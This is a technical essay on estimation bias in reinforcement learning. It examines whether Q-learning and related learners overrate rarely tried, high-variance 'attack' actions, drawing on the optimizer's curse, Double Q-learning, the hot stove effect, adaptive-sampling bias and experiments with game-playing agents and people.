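Value estimates usually rise early in training if they start at 0 and the payoffs are positive. Suppose the learning rate is a constant 0.1 and the agent trades 100 times and attacks nine times, with the attacks spread evenly among the trades. Ignoring noise, the estimate for trade reaches 6.3, while the estimate for attack reaches only 2.5. The gap is 3.9 instead of the true 1, so late updating makes attack look much worse than it is.

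The error reverses when the estimates start too high and are falling. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) works through an example with one state, two actions that both have a true value of 0, and γ = 0.9. The agent updates one action on 90% of steps and the other on 10%. The estimate for the frequently updated action starts at −20, and the estimate for the rarely updated one starts at +1.

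With a learning rate of 0.05, the underestimate of 20 is gone after about 70 steps on average. The much smaller overestimate still has half its size after about 1,400. Two things slow its correction:

- The agent updates that action on only one step in ten.
- The target for that action is 90% of its own current estimate, so each update has little to correct.

The overestimate also raises the other action's estimate, which reaches 81/89, or 91%, of it. Both actions are now overrated, and the rarely updated one stays ahead by the remaining 9%. The argument about attacks therefore needs an exception in a single-state game, because a rarely updated action can keep both an old overestimate and the top rank.

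However, Lee's example fixes how often the agent updates each action. A learner that acted on its estimates would instead choose the overrated action most of the time. If it updated that action on 90% of steps, the overestimate would shrink about nine times as fast.

Lee also proves a more general result by treating positive and negative errors separately. The highest estimate in a situation cannot be lower than the estimate for the truly best action, so underrating the other actions does not lower the target, but overrating any one of them can raise it. As a result, Lee's guarantee for how fast underestimates disappear is at least as good as the one for overestimates, and sometimes better. These guarantees limit how long errors can last, but as Lee points out, they do not show that Q-learning overestimates in every problem.

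### The roulette experiment

The best-known demonstration of the bias involves gambling, so it appears to support the claim that Q-learning overrates erratic actions. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulated a roulette player with 171 actions. Of these, 170 were one-dollar bets, such as a bet on a single number or on a colour, and nearly all of them lost 5.3 cents on average. The remaining action was to walk away, which ended the game and paid nothing. After any bet, the player chose again from the same 171 actions.

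The discount factor was 0.95. In each trial, the program updated all 171 actions at once, so no action was tried less often than the others. A bet's true value is about −$0.05, because the best action after it is to leave. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, which falls more slowly, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64.

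The narrow range of values suggests that Q-learning inflates the bets because they continue the game, rather than because their payoffs are erratic. A $1 bet on a single number returns $36 with a chance of 1 in 38, so its payoff has a standard deviation of about $5.76. A $1 bet on red returns $2 nearly half the time, with a standard deviation of about $1. If each bet's inflation came from its own variance, the single numbers should be far more overrated than the colours. But all 170 values lie within four cents of each other, and chance in the payoffs would produce differences of about that size.

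Every bet leads to the same next situation, so every bet's target includes 0.95 times the highest estimate at the table. The target for walking away has no such term. The overestimation still requires erratic payoffs, because without noise the maximum would have no errors to pick out. But noise from the single-number bets inflates the estimates for the steadier bets on red as much as it inflates their own.

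Two more actions would have made the experiment a cleaner test. A player who sat out a spin at no cost or risk would be in the same position as one who had just bet, so Q-learning should value waiting at over $21. A high-variance bet that ended the game should get no inflation. Van Hasselt included neither action, so every high-variance action in the experiment also continues the game. Still, the formula for the target leaves little doubt about how Q-learning would value the two actions.

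The learning rate explains why the error lasted so long. If every bet is overrated by the same amount, the next target is overrated by 95% of that amount, so each update reduces the error by only the learning rate times the remaining 5%. With a learning rate of 1/n, 100,000 updates remove less than half of this shared error, even if no new errors arise.

An action that ends relations with a neighbour, such as a raid that breaks off contact for good, corresponds to walking away from the table. An action that continues relations corresponds to placing a bet, and this includes both daily skirmishes and daily trade.

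### Double Q-learning and the opposite error

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them. To update table A, the agent looks up which action has the highest estimate in the next situation according to A, but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a) ], where a\* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, ·)

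When it updates B, the tables swap roles. An action may look best in A because of a few lucky rewards, but B has learned from different rewards, so those lucky rewards do not raise its estimate for that action.

The procedure can instead underestimate values. If B is right on average, the target contains the true value of whichever action A picks, which is lower than the best action's true value whenever A picks wrongly. Van Hasselt proves that the result is too low on average unless A always picks an action that is truly best.

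In the main example, Double Q-learning splits the data in half, which raises attack's standard error from 2 to about 2.8. Table A then picks attack in about 36% of runs, and table B's estimate of attack averages 0. The choice between trade and attack is worth 1, but its average estimate is 0.64. Double Q-learning therefore underestimates the choice by 0.36, while ordinary Q-learning overestimates it by 0.40.

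Double Q-learning works well for the roulette player because a wrong choice at the table costs only about five cents. The underestimate must therefore be small, and van Hasselt found no significant one. But in a war where some tactics are disastrous and the agent can't yet tell which, Double Q-learning makes starting the war look worse than it is. In the two-sided example of Döring and colleagues, it can underrate both sides so much that the agent prefers a third action that leads to neither.

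An agent can also act more accurately without having more accurate values. Van Hasselt tested both methods on the 3×3 grid described earlier and reports that Double Q-learning earned much better rewards, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting position was not much closer to the true 0.36.

Later tests have found biases in both directions. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran Sutton and Barto's two-state example and found that Double Q-learning agents still went left slightly more often than exploration required. In a one-state test with noisy rewards, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* found that Q-learning overestimated values and Double Q-learning underestimated them, and both biases grew as the number of actions rose from 20 to 80. Van Hasselt's proof does not explain the underestimation, because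 all the actions in the test were equally good and no choice could be wrong. The proof assumes that both tables are right on average, which may not hold when an agent uses its own estimates to decide what to try next.

### Evidence from Atari games

In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. The network of this kind most often studied, DQN, learns to play Atari video games from the screen image. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed that it overestimated action values, sometimes vastly, even though the games they used were deterministic. Erratic payoffs are therefore not the only source of the noise. A network that generalises imperfectly from one screen to another also makes errors, and the maximum picks out the high ones. (These errors can be especially large for unsupported actions.)

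Their method, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second set of estimates. The copy shares many of the network's errors, so the method removes only part of the bias. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two sets of estimates, each updated using the other, as in the original algorithm. They compared the two methods on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game.

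Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The new method reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and played better in 47. Its score relative to human players, averaged over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher.

Bias was less closely tied to performance than these figures suggest. In the main version, the two sets of estimates share most of one network. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set its own network, the agents often underestimated action values, and their advantage over Double DQN fell to 23%. When the researchers also split the stored experience between the two networks, the estimates fell further and the agents played substantially worse. The researchers conclude that overestimation can help or harm, depending on the situation.

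These results establish that the bias persists in large networks and that learning with two sets of estimates reduces it. The researchers measured overestimation by comparing the predicted value of each action the agent took with the reward it later collected, and averaged this over whole games. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks, since the average can't show whether shooting was more overestimated than dodging.

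### Which learners take such a maximum

Q-learning and DQN take an explicit maximum over action values. Actor-critic methods, another common family, do something similar with a critic that learns action values and a separate actor that chooses actions. In the versions discussed here, training adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. The critic's target uses an action chosen by the actor instead of an explicit maximum, but if the actor chooses actions whose values the critic overestimates, the target is inflated much as in Q-learning. Döring and colleagues include the critics of such methods among the learners that overestimation harms. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower value, an idea related to Maxmin Q-learning.

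How strongly this happens depends on how closely the actor follows the critic's errors. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, trained small actor-critic agents with two kinds of target and added random noise to the values in them. Targets that took a maximum settled above the true values, while those that averaged over the actor's own choices were hardly affected. But the noise was fresh at every update and the actor was never exposed to it, so the actor could not learn to favour overrated actions. It could do so if the critic's errors persisted.

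SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning, uses the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next. Its formula contains no maximum either, and an agent that chose its actions without regard to its estimates would avoid the bias. But most agents use their estimates to choose. An agent that has two actions and explores 10% of the time takes the one with the higher estimate 95% of the time. In the trade-or-attack example, the value that SARSA passes back is then about 0.36 too high, compared with 0.40 for Q-learning. Nagarajan and colleagues describe Q-learning as a version of SARSA whose target always assumes the highest-rated action.

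Policy-gradient methods that learn no values avoid this form of inflation. They make an action more or less likely according to the total reward that followed it. A lucky raid can still make raiding too likely, but these methods have no value estimates, so they can't pass the highest one back.

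## Whether attacks are rarely tried and erratic in payoff

Premise 3 is that aggressive actions have erratic payoffs and are rarely tried. The trade-or-attack example assumed both by giving raids a payoff spread of 6 and only nine trials. Some aggressive actions fit both claims, but others fit only one or neither.

### Payoff spread in three simple games

Suppose an agent plays a two-player game against an opponent who makes each of two moves half the time, whatever the agent does. Each of the agent's own moves then has two equally likely payoffs, and its spread is half the distance between them. Three standard games give very different results:

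- **Hawk-dove.** Two players contest a prize worth 2. A hawk takes the prize from a dove, and two doves split it. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that costs 10, so a fight pays −4 on average.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0.
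- **Stag hunt.** A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other player does too, and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare always gets 3. Hunting hare counts as defection, because it leaves a partner who hunts stag with nothing.

| Game | Spread of the aggressive or defecting move | Spread of the peaceful move | Better move against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove | 3 (hawk: 2 or −4) | 0.5 (dove: 1 or 0) | Dove, by 1.5 |
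| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 (defect: 5 or 1) | 1.5 (cooperate: 3 or 0) | Defect, by 1.5 |
| Stag hunt | 0 (hare: always 3) | 2 (stag: 4 or 0) | Hare, by 1 |

The premise clearly holds in hawk-dove. If the agent tries both moves equally often, hawk accounts for 36 times as much overestimation as dove, because each action's share is proportional to its squared standard error. (Counting each fight as a win or loss, instead of using the average of −4, raises hawk's spread to about 5.2.) In the prisoner's dilemma, defection accounts for only about 1.8 times as much overestimation as cooperation. In the stag hunt, all the overestimation comes from the cooperative move.

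The games also differ in the mistakes that noise can cause. Suppose the agent tries each move nine times and then picks the one with the higher average. In hawk-dove, it wrongly prefers hawk in about 7% of runs. In the stag hunt, it wrongly prefers stag in about 9%, so it cooperates too much. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the better move against an opponent who doesn't react, so overrating it does no harm. The only possible mistake is to cooperate, which the agent does in about 3% of runs.

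A general rule lies behind these results. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating too. Fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for being exploited. A defector gets T or P, and a cooperator gets R or S. As long as a player never does worse because the other cooperates, defection has the larger spread when

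T − P > R − S, which is the same as T − R > P − S

The left side of the second inequality measures greed and the right side measures fear, so defection has the more erratic payoff exactly when greed is greater than fear. How often the opponent cooperates doesn't affect this comparison, because it scales both spreads by the same factor.

Premise 3 therefore fits attacks made for gain better than attacks made out of distrust, because an agent that breaks off cooperation for fear of betrayal is often choosing the steadier option. A small change to the payoffs can also make both moves equally variable. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma given by Leibo and colleagues, exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, so greed and fear are equal and both moves have a spread of 1.5.

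An opponent who plays each move half the time is also the most unpredictable, which favours the premise that attacks have erratic payoffs. If the opponent chooses dove 90% of the time, every spread in hawk-dove falls to 60% of its value in the table. If it always fights back, hawk's average payoff is −4, and the only remaining variance comes from who wins the fight. Reliable retaliation therefore makes an attack less attractive and easier to value correctly.

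### How exploration sets the sample count

How often an agent tries an action depends largely on what it already prefers. If it has two actions and moves at random 10% of the time, it takes the less favoured one about 50 times in 1,000 rounds. An agent that usually defects therefore rarely tries cooperation.

The next table combines these counts with the spreads from the three games. Each entry is the overestimation that the aggressive or defecting move contributes, divided by what the peaceful move contributes. These ratios assume that the counts are fixed and the errors are normally distributed.

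| Game | Agent that usually plays the peaceful move | Agent that usually plays the aggressive move |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove | 684 | 1.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 34 | 0.09 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 0 |

Hawk remains the noisier move even for an agent that plays it 19 times as often as dove, because its payoffs vary much more. In the prisoner's dilemma, which move is noisier depends on the agent's habit. For a habitual defector, cooperation contributes about 11 times as much overestimation as defection. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a learner has good reason to become a habitual defector in this game when its opponent doesn't react to its moves.

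Other exploration rules can weaken the link between preference and sample count. One common rule adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, and the bonus is larger for actions the agent has tried less. An agent that follows this rule keeps trying a neglected attack until it has enough evidence that the attack is worse. This makes its estimate of the attack's value more accurate, but the agent attacks more often while learning.

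### Attacks in Gathering and Wolfpack

In larger games, an agent may have to learn to combine several moves to attack. Leibo and colleagues studied this in 2017 by training pairs of DQN agents on two simple video games.

In the first game, Gathering, players collect apples worth one point each, and every apple grows back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival brings no reward, so the only benefit is having the apples to oneself while the rival is gone.

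The researchers measured aggression by how often agents fired while both agents were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more where apples grew back slowly or where hits removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

Firing the beam was not rare. The agents had eight actions and began by moving entirely at random, so at first they fired on about one step in eight. The share of random moves later fell to 10%, which still produced about 12 random shots per 1,000-step episode. The agents learned from a store of their latest 100,000 steps, which would hold about 1,250 random shots even if they never fired otherwise.

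A successful attack, though, is much harder to produce by chance, because the agent has to line up with a moving rival and hit it twice. Once random moves have fallen to 10%, an agent that fires only at random has a 1 in 6,400 chance of firing on both of any two given steps. So an agent can have fired the beam many times but rarely completed a successful attack.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks fired more often in Gathering, which suggests that defection is harder to learn than cooperation. Their explanation is that aiming at a rival is difficult, whereas an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring the rival.

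In their other game, Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than defecting. Two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby when one of them touches it. A wolf defects by hunting alone. To cooperate, it must either find its partner before the hunt or wait beside the prey until the partner arrives. Larger networks led to *less* defection here. Random moves therefore seldom produce attacks in Gathering, whereas in Wolfpack they seldom produce cooperation.

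These results don't suggest that the agents attacked because they overrated attacks. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, as one would expect if attacking had a real but delayed benefit. Agents that stored a million steps of experience fired less than those that stored 100,000. The extra data could have corrected an overestimate, but Leibo and colleagues argue that extra experience helps agents dodge more than it helps them aim. They did not compare the agents' estimates with the rewards that followed, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Both agents were also learning at the same time, which can itself cause cycles (*What happens when Q-learners play each other*).

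Aggression also appeared in the same game under a method that does not estimate action values, so that aggression cannot have come from noisy estimates of what attacking was worth. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for a ten-player version of Gathering, then revised them three times. When the models received only the average reward as feedback, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. When they also received measures such as equality and peace, their programs divided the map into territories and never attacked. Gemini's programs earned almost the same total reward under both kinds of feedback.

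### When more trials make an estimate noisier

Even when attacks are rare, a small sample count makes an estimate noisy only if the agent averages its rewards. Many agents instead use a constant learning rate η. The latest reward then has weight η, the one before it η(1 − η), and so on. For independent rewards, squaring these weights and adding them up gives the variance of the estimate after n trials:

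variance = σ² × η/(2 − η) × (1 − (1 − η)^(2n))

Factories use the same formula to set alarm limits for production processes, and the lecture notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive it for that purpose. The table compares the formula with a plain average for η = 0.1 and payoffs with a spread of 1.

| Trials | Variance of a plain average | Variance with a constant rate | Weight of the starting estimate with a constant rate |
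|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 66% |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.045 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.053 | Almost 0% |

More trials reduce the noise in a plain average, but with a constant learning rate they increase the noise until it levels off. Suppose attack and trade have equally erratic payoffs, and the agent has attacked four times and traded 100 times. Its estimate for trade then has about 1.75 times the variance of its estimate for attack, so trade contributes more of the overestimation that comes from noise. This reverses the part of premise 2 about sample counts.

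The estimate for attack has little noise because it has barely moved from its starting value, which may be badly wrong. After four trials, 66% of any error in the starting value remains. This remaining error exceeds the typical noise if the starting value was wrong by more than about a quarter of the payoff spread.

In the trade-or-attack example, where the agent has attacked nine times, the starting value matters a great deal. With η = 0.1, the standard error is about 1.3 instead of 2 for attack, and about 0.23 instead of 0.1 for trade.

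| Starting value of both estimates | Average estimate for attack (true value 0) | Chance that the agent prefers attack |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.9 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 77% |

With plain averages, the figure was 31% regardless of the starting values. With a constant learning rate, an agent that rarely attacks keeps its estimate of attacking close to the starting value, whether high or low. An agent that starts all its estimates at 0 therefore tends to overrate an attack that loses on average and underrate one that gains on average.

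The learning rate also affects overestimation in neural networks, although this formula does not apply to them directly. In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*, Chen, Schomaker and Wiering (2021) trained networks with Q-learning to navigate mazes. In a maze with no randomness, the true value of the starting position was −3.28. The highest constant rate produced an average estimate of −1.71, whereas a rate that fell during training produced −3.28. The researchers attribute the overestimation to the network's own errors, as in the deterministic Atari games.

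Very low rates instead caused underestimation in a task where the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The true value was about 20, but after 500 attempts the two lowest rates had produced estimates of only 8.1 and 0.4. Starting values seem to be the cause again, because networks usually begin with estimates near zero. The experiment measured only the highest estimate in the starting position, so it can't show whether rarely tried actions had larger errors than familiar ones.

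### Rare disasters and rare jackpots

A small sample can also mislead most learners even when they don't take a maximum or choose among estimates. Suppose an attack gains 1 in the 95% of cases where the victim gives in and loses 30 in the 5% where the victim fights back. Its true value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55. After ten attacks, about 60% of learners (0.95¹⁰) have never met a victim who fights back, so they estimate the attack's value at 1, which is 1.55 too high. If peace is worth 0, these learners all prefer to attack.

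The average estimate across all learners is still correct, because the other 40% have seen at least one disaster and underestimate the attack by about 2.3 on average, which cancels the majority's overestimates. In the earlier examples with normal errors, an unbiased estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low, but here it is too high for most learners because the payoffs are lopsided. If the payoffs had the same mean and spread but the errors were normal, only about 40% of learners would rate the attack above 0.

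The error reverses when an attack usually loses a little and occasionally wins a lot. Suppose an attack loses 1 in 95% of cases and wins 30 in the other 5%. Its expected value is +0.55, but after ten trials 60% of learners have seen only losses and rate it at −1. An agent whose raids usually fail but occasionally bring a large gain will therefore probably raid less than it should. Peaceful actions can also have lopsided payoffs. If trusting a neighbour works well for years and then ends in a ruinous betrayal, most learners with little experience will overrate trust.

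More trials correct the error only slowly. In the 1,000 rounds described earlier, exploration gave the less favoured action about 50 trials. After 50 attacks, each with a 5% chance of disaster, about 28% of learners still have a positive average payoff because they have had at most one disaster.

People who learn from small samples make the same mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues let students sample two gambles as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. The students typically drew about seven times from each gamble, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would predict.

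One of the problems offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who learned by sampling, 72% took the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the odds. Students who sampled made the opposite error when the choice was between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32. Eighteen of the 25 never saw the prize while sampling, and only 20% chose the gamble, compared with 48% of those who read the odds.

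Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed these data in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* to test whether the students had misjudged what they saw. They concluded that sampling error accounts for almost all of the effect. In their own replication, participants' estimates of the probabilities closely matched the frequencies they had seen. The explanation is therefore mainly statistical, and it should apply to any learner that relies on a few samples, including a program.

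The students could sample freely before making a choice that counted. A learner whose every trial counts may also give up on an action after bad results (*How learning from one's own choices makes the same actions look worse than they are*). Fujikawa (2009) points out in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that this avoidance works against small-sample optimism when the rare outcome is bad and adds to small-sample pessimism when the rare outcome is a jackpot.

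His results fit that pattern. Participants made 400 choices in each problem and saw only the payoff of the option they had chosen. When they could take a guaranteed 3 points or an 80% chance of 4, they gambled 48% of the time, although the gamble paid more on average and in most rounds. When the gamble was a 10% chance of 32 points, they chose it only 22% of the time. Rare disasters are therefore less likely to make an agent too aggressive if it learns only from the attacks it chooses to make.

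With a constant learning rate, however, the optimism can keep returning. For the attack that gains 1 or loses 30, with η = 0.1, a disaster lowers an estimate of 1 to −2.1, but eleven successful attacks in a row bring it back above 0. An agent that attacks on a fixed schedule will rate the attack above 0 nearly half the time, however long it continues, whereas a plain average would eventually settle at −0.55.

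Language models can behave like learners with a very high constant learning rate. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose 100 times between nothing and a gamble that gained 1 with 90% probability and lost 10 otherwise. The gamble lost 0.1 on average, yet the models took it in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received the history of past rounds. When the researchers reversed the signs, which made the gamble worth taking, the models chose it in only 14% to 49% of rounds.

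The models saw the payoffs of both options after every round, so these errors cannot come from not trying one of them. In the gamble with the rare loss, 81% to 98% of their choices went to the option with the higher payoff in the previous round. A Q-learner facing a single repeated choice would behave the same way if it saw both payoffs, had a learning rate of 1 and gave no weight to future rewards. After a rare loss, it would avoid the gamble for one round and then choose it again. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

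## How learning from one's own choices makes the same actions look worse than they are

The trade-or-attack example fixed the number of raids at nine before the agent had seen any results. Most learners instead raid more when raids look good. If the first raids go well by luck, the agent raids again and discovers that it was too optimistic, but if they go badly by luck, it stops raiding and keeps its low estimate. Learning therefore corrects overestimates faster than underestimates, which is a serious problem for the claim that agents overestimate aggressive actions most.

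Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any lid again, even a cold one. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against risky and novel options. Premise 3 describes attacks in nearly the same terms, as erratic and rarely tried, so the properties that were supposed to cause overestimates of their value can also cause underestimates.

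### Why a bad start lasts longer than a good one

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives a small example. A learner tries an action twice, and its payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0. If these two payoffs average more than zero, the learner tries the action ten more times. Otherwise it tries it only once more. Its final estimate is the plain average of all the payoffs it has seen.

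If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more trials follow. Their expected payoff is 0, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more trial follows, and the expected final estimate is −2/3. The bad start is as likely as the good one, but it leaves the expected estimate four times as far from the true value of 0.

Over all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141 when the payoff spread is 1 and −0.705 when it is 5. In both cases, about 58% to 59% of learners end up below zero. Denrell's general formula is

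average error = −[σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

where k is the number of first trials, h and l are the numbers of further trials after a good and a bad start, and c is the average that counts as a good start. In the example c is 0, so the error is simply proportional to the spread σ.

If the alternative is trade, worth 1, a sensible agent would set c at 1, which makes the spread matter even more. An action with a spread of 1 seldom looks better than trade, so nearly every learner takes the small sample, and the average underestimate is only 0.05. For an attack with a spread of 6, it is 0.82. Higher variance therefore increases the average underestimate of attack, as well as the overestimate among agents that choose it.

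Denrell proves that the error is negative for any payoff distribution, as long as a better start leads to more trials. The same holds for a learner with a constant learning rate if its starting estimate is correct. The error is positive if a bad start leads to *more* trials, as it might if a trainer assigned extra practice on whatever the agent did badly.

Bayesian learners, which combine their data with a correct prior, are right on average, but their beliefs are still lopsided. Denrell gave such learners the same schedule of two trials and then ten or one, with true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their beliefs averaged 0, yet 53.4% of them ended with a belief below 0 when the payoffs had a variance of 1, and 57.7% when the variance was 5. Most of the low beliefs rest on three trials, so the prior keeps them close to 0, while most of the high ones rest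 on twelve and can be further from 0. Most agents in such a population would think poorly of attacking, even though each had reasoned correctly from its own data.

### When the underestimate is large

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under many common learning rules, the average payoff recorded for each action after any fixed number of rounds is, in expectation, no higher than its true value. These rules include always taking the action with the highest average, with or without some random exploration.

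They work out a case with two actions that each pay 0 or 1. The agent tries both once, then gives a third trial to whichever did better. Call the actions trade and attack, let them pay off with probabilities p and q, and let trade win ties. The estimate for attack is then too low on average by

½ q(1 − q)(1 − p)

With q = 0.5, this is 0.0625 if trade succeeds half the time and 0.0125 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The agent attacks on the third trial only if attack has succeeded and trade has failed, so when trade rarely fails, the outcome of the first attack rarely affects the agent's next choice. Nie and colleagues suggest that the bias is largest when a single result can change how often the agent tries an action in future. Like the optimizer's curse, the bias matters little for an attack that is obviously ruinous.

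More exploration reduces the bias, but slowly. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) studies UCB1, a standard rule that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. In the long run, the underestimate measured in standard errors is proportional to the action's payoff spread, and over T rounds it shrinks only as 1/√(log T). Going from a thousand rounds to a million removes less than a third of it. If a single action is best, its bias is much smaller. So when trade is better than attack, the agent underrates attack while judging trade almost correctly, which biases the comparison toward trade.

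The effect also changes what agents do. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) considers a choice between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that wins or loses 1 with equal chance. The agent takes the action with the higher average payoff so far and explores less over time. Although both options have the same expected payoff, the probability that the agent takes the safe one approaches 100%.

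The proof tracks the agent's total winnings from the gamble. While the total is positive, the agent gambles nearly every round, so the total moves quickly and soon falls back to zero. Once it is negative, the agent gambles only when exploring, so the total hardly moves. The total therefore spends nearly all its time below zero. In a simulation where the gamble was better by 0.1 on average, the agent still avoided it for a long time.

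Adding a large enough bonus for rarely tried actions made the agent indifferent between equally good options. But when Haupt and Narayanan reweighted the payoffs so that each estimate was right on average, their simulated agent came to prefer the risky action, so unbiased estimates are evidently not enough to make an agent neutral about risk.

### Why agents that attack can still be too optimistic

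Nie and colleagues show that estimates are too low on average, whereas the optimizer's curse makes the chosen action's estimate too high. Both can be true of the same agents. Shin and colleagues give an identity that helps to explain why:

average error of an estimate = −Cov(estimate, count) / E[count]

Here the count is the number of times the agent has tried the action, E[count] is its average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if higher estimates tend to go with higher counts. The derivation is short:

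1. The total payoff from an action equals its estimate multiplied by its count.
2. The average total equals the true value multiplied by the average count. This holds even if the agent uses past results to decide when to try the action, because it cannot foresee the next payoff.
3. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Applying this to the first step and rearranging gives the identity.

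In Denrell's example with a spread of 1, learners that made twelve trials ended with an average estimate of +0.094, and those that made three ended with −0.376. The covariance between the number of trials and the final estimate is 1.06, and the average number of trials is 7.5, so the average error is −1.06/7.5 = −0.141.

Trying an action more when it does well lowers its estimate on average, while picking the action that looks best raises it. Shin and colleagues also show that ending the experiment sooner when an action does well raises its estimate. They prove each of the three effects for the case where the other two decisions don't depend on the results.

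The trade-or-attack example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the agent can make at most nine raids, each bringing +6 or −6 with equal probability, and knows that trade is worth exactly 1.

| Rule for raiding | Average estimate for attack (true value 0) | Agents that prefer attack at the end | Their average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make nine raids whatever happens | 0 | 25% | 2.6 |
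| Raid only while raids look better than trade | −2.7 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Raid on schedule, but end training once raids look better than trade | +2.9 | 71% | 4.7 |

(The 25% differs from the earlier 31% because the payoffs here take only two values.)

Agents that raid only while raiding looks worthwhile underestimate the value of attacking by 2.7 on average, mostly because half of them lose their first raid and never try another. Nie and colleagues describe this bias. Choosing its own trials makes an agent less likely to attack by mistake, but the one in ten agents that still prefer attacking at the end overestimate its value by 3.0, which is the optimizer's curse.

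Shin and colleagues think the title of Nie and colleagues' paper is misleading because practitioners may conclude that they can safely trust the estimate of an action that has done well. Their counterexample is lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. It tries promising options more often, stops when it has tried one much more than all the others together, and reports that one. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's estimate is always too high on average, despite the adaptive sampling.

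### Training that stops when attack looks profitable

The last rule in the table reverses the hot stove effect. Raids follow a schedule, so the agent tries again after a bad start, but training ends after a good one. Half the agents finish after one lucky raid with an estimate of 6, and across all agents the estimate for attack is 2.9 too high on average. Under this rule, Premise 4 is true even of attack's average estimate, although the game has no later choices to inflate it.

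An even simpler stopping rule has the same effect. Shin and colleagues consider an experiment that alternates between two options and ends at the first success of the first one. If that option succeeds with probability μ, its recorded success rate averages

μ ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ)

If raids succeed 10% of the time and a developer trains an agent until its first successful raid, the observed success rate will average about 26%, roughly two and a half times the true rate.

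A statistical test that stops early can distort the estimates of both options it compares. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that sampled two options in turn and stopped once the first was ahead of the second by a set margin, or after 200 samples. On average, the test overestimated the first option and underestimated the second, both when the options were equally good and when the first was better. If a developer used such a test to decide when an agent had learned to attack profitably, the agent would finish training with too high an estimate for attack and too low an estimate for trade.

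The agent may correct these errors if it keeps learning after training ends, but the errors will remain if the developer freezes its estimates at that point.

### Evidence from trained agents and from animals

In several experiments, neural-network agents gave up on useful actions after early losses. In *ColorGrid* (2025), one agent had to infer which coloured blocks a leader was seeking and help collect them. When the average reward for trying a block was negative, the agent learned to avoid every block, including the right ones. It did better when the researchers changed the penalty for wrong blocks gradually during training, which let it explore early.

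*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to follow a path and received a small penalty for each step off it. The penalty did not change the best strategy, since an agent that had learned the path would never incur it. Yet every type of network tested ended with a success rate of zero. The agents wandered among squares they had learned were safe until time ran out. Bonuses for exploring brought two of the network types back to success rates of 55% to 60%.

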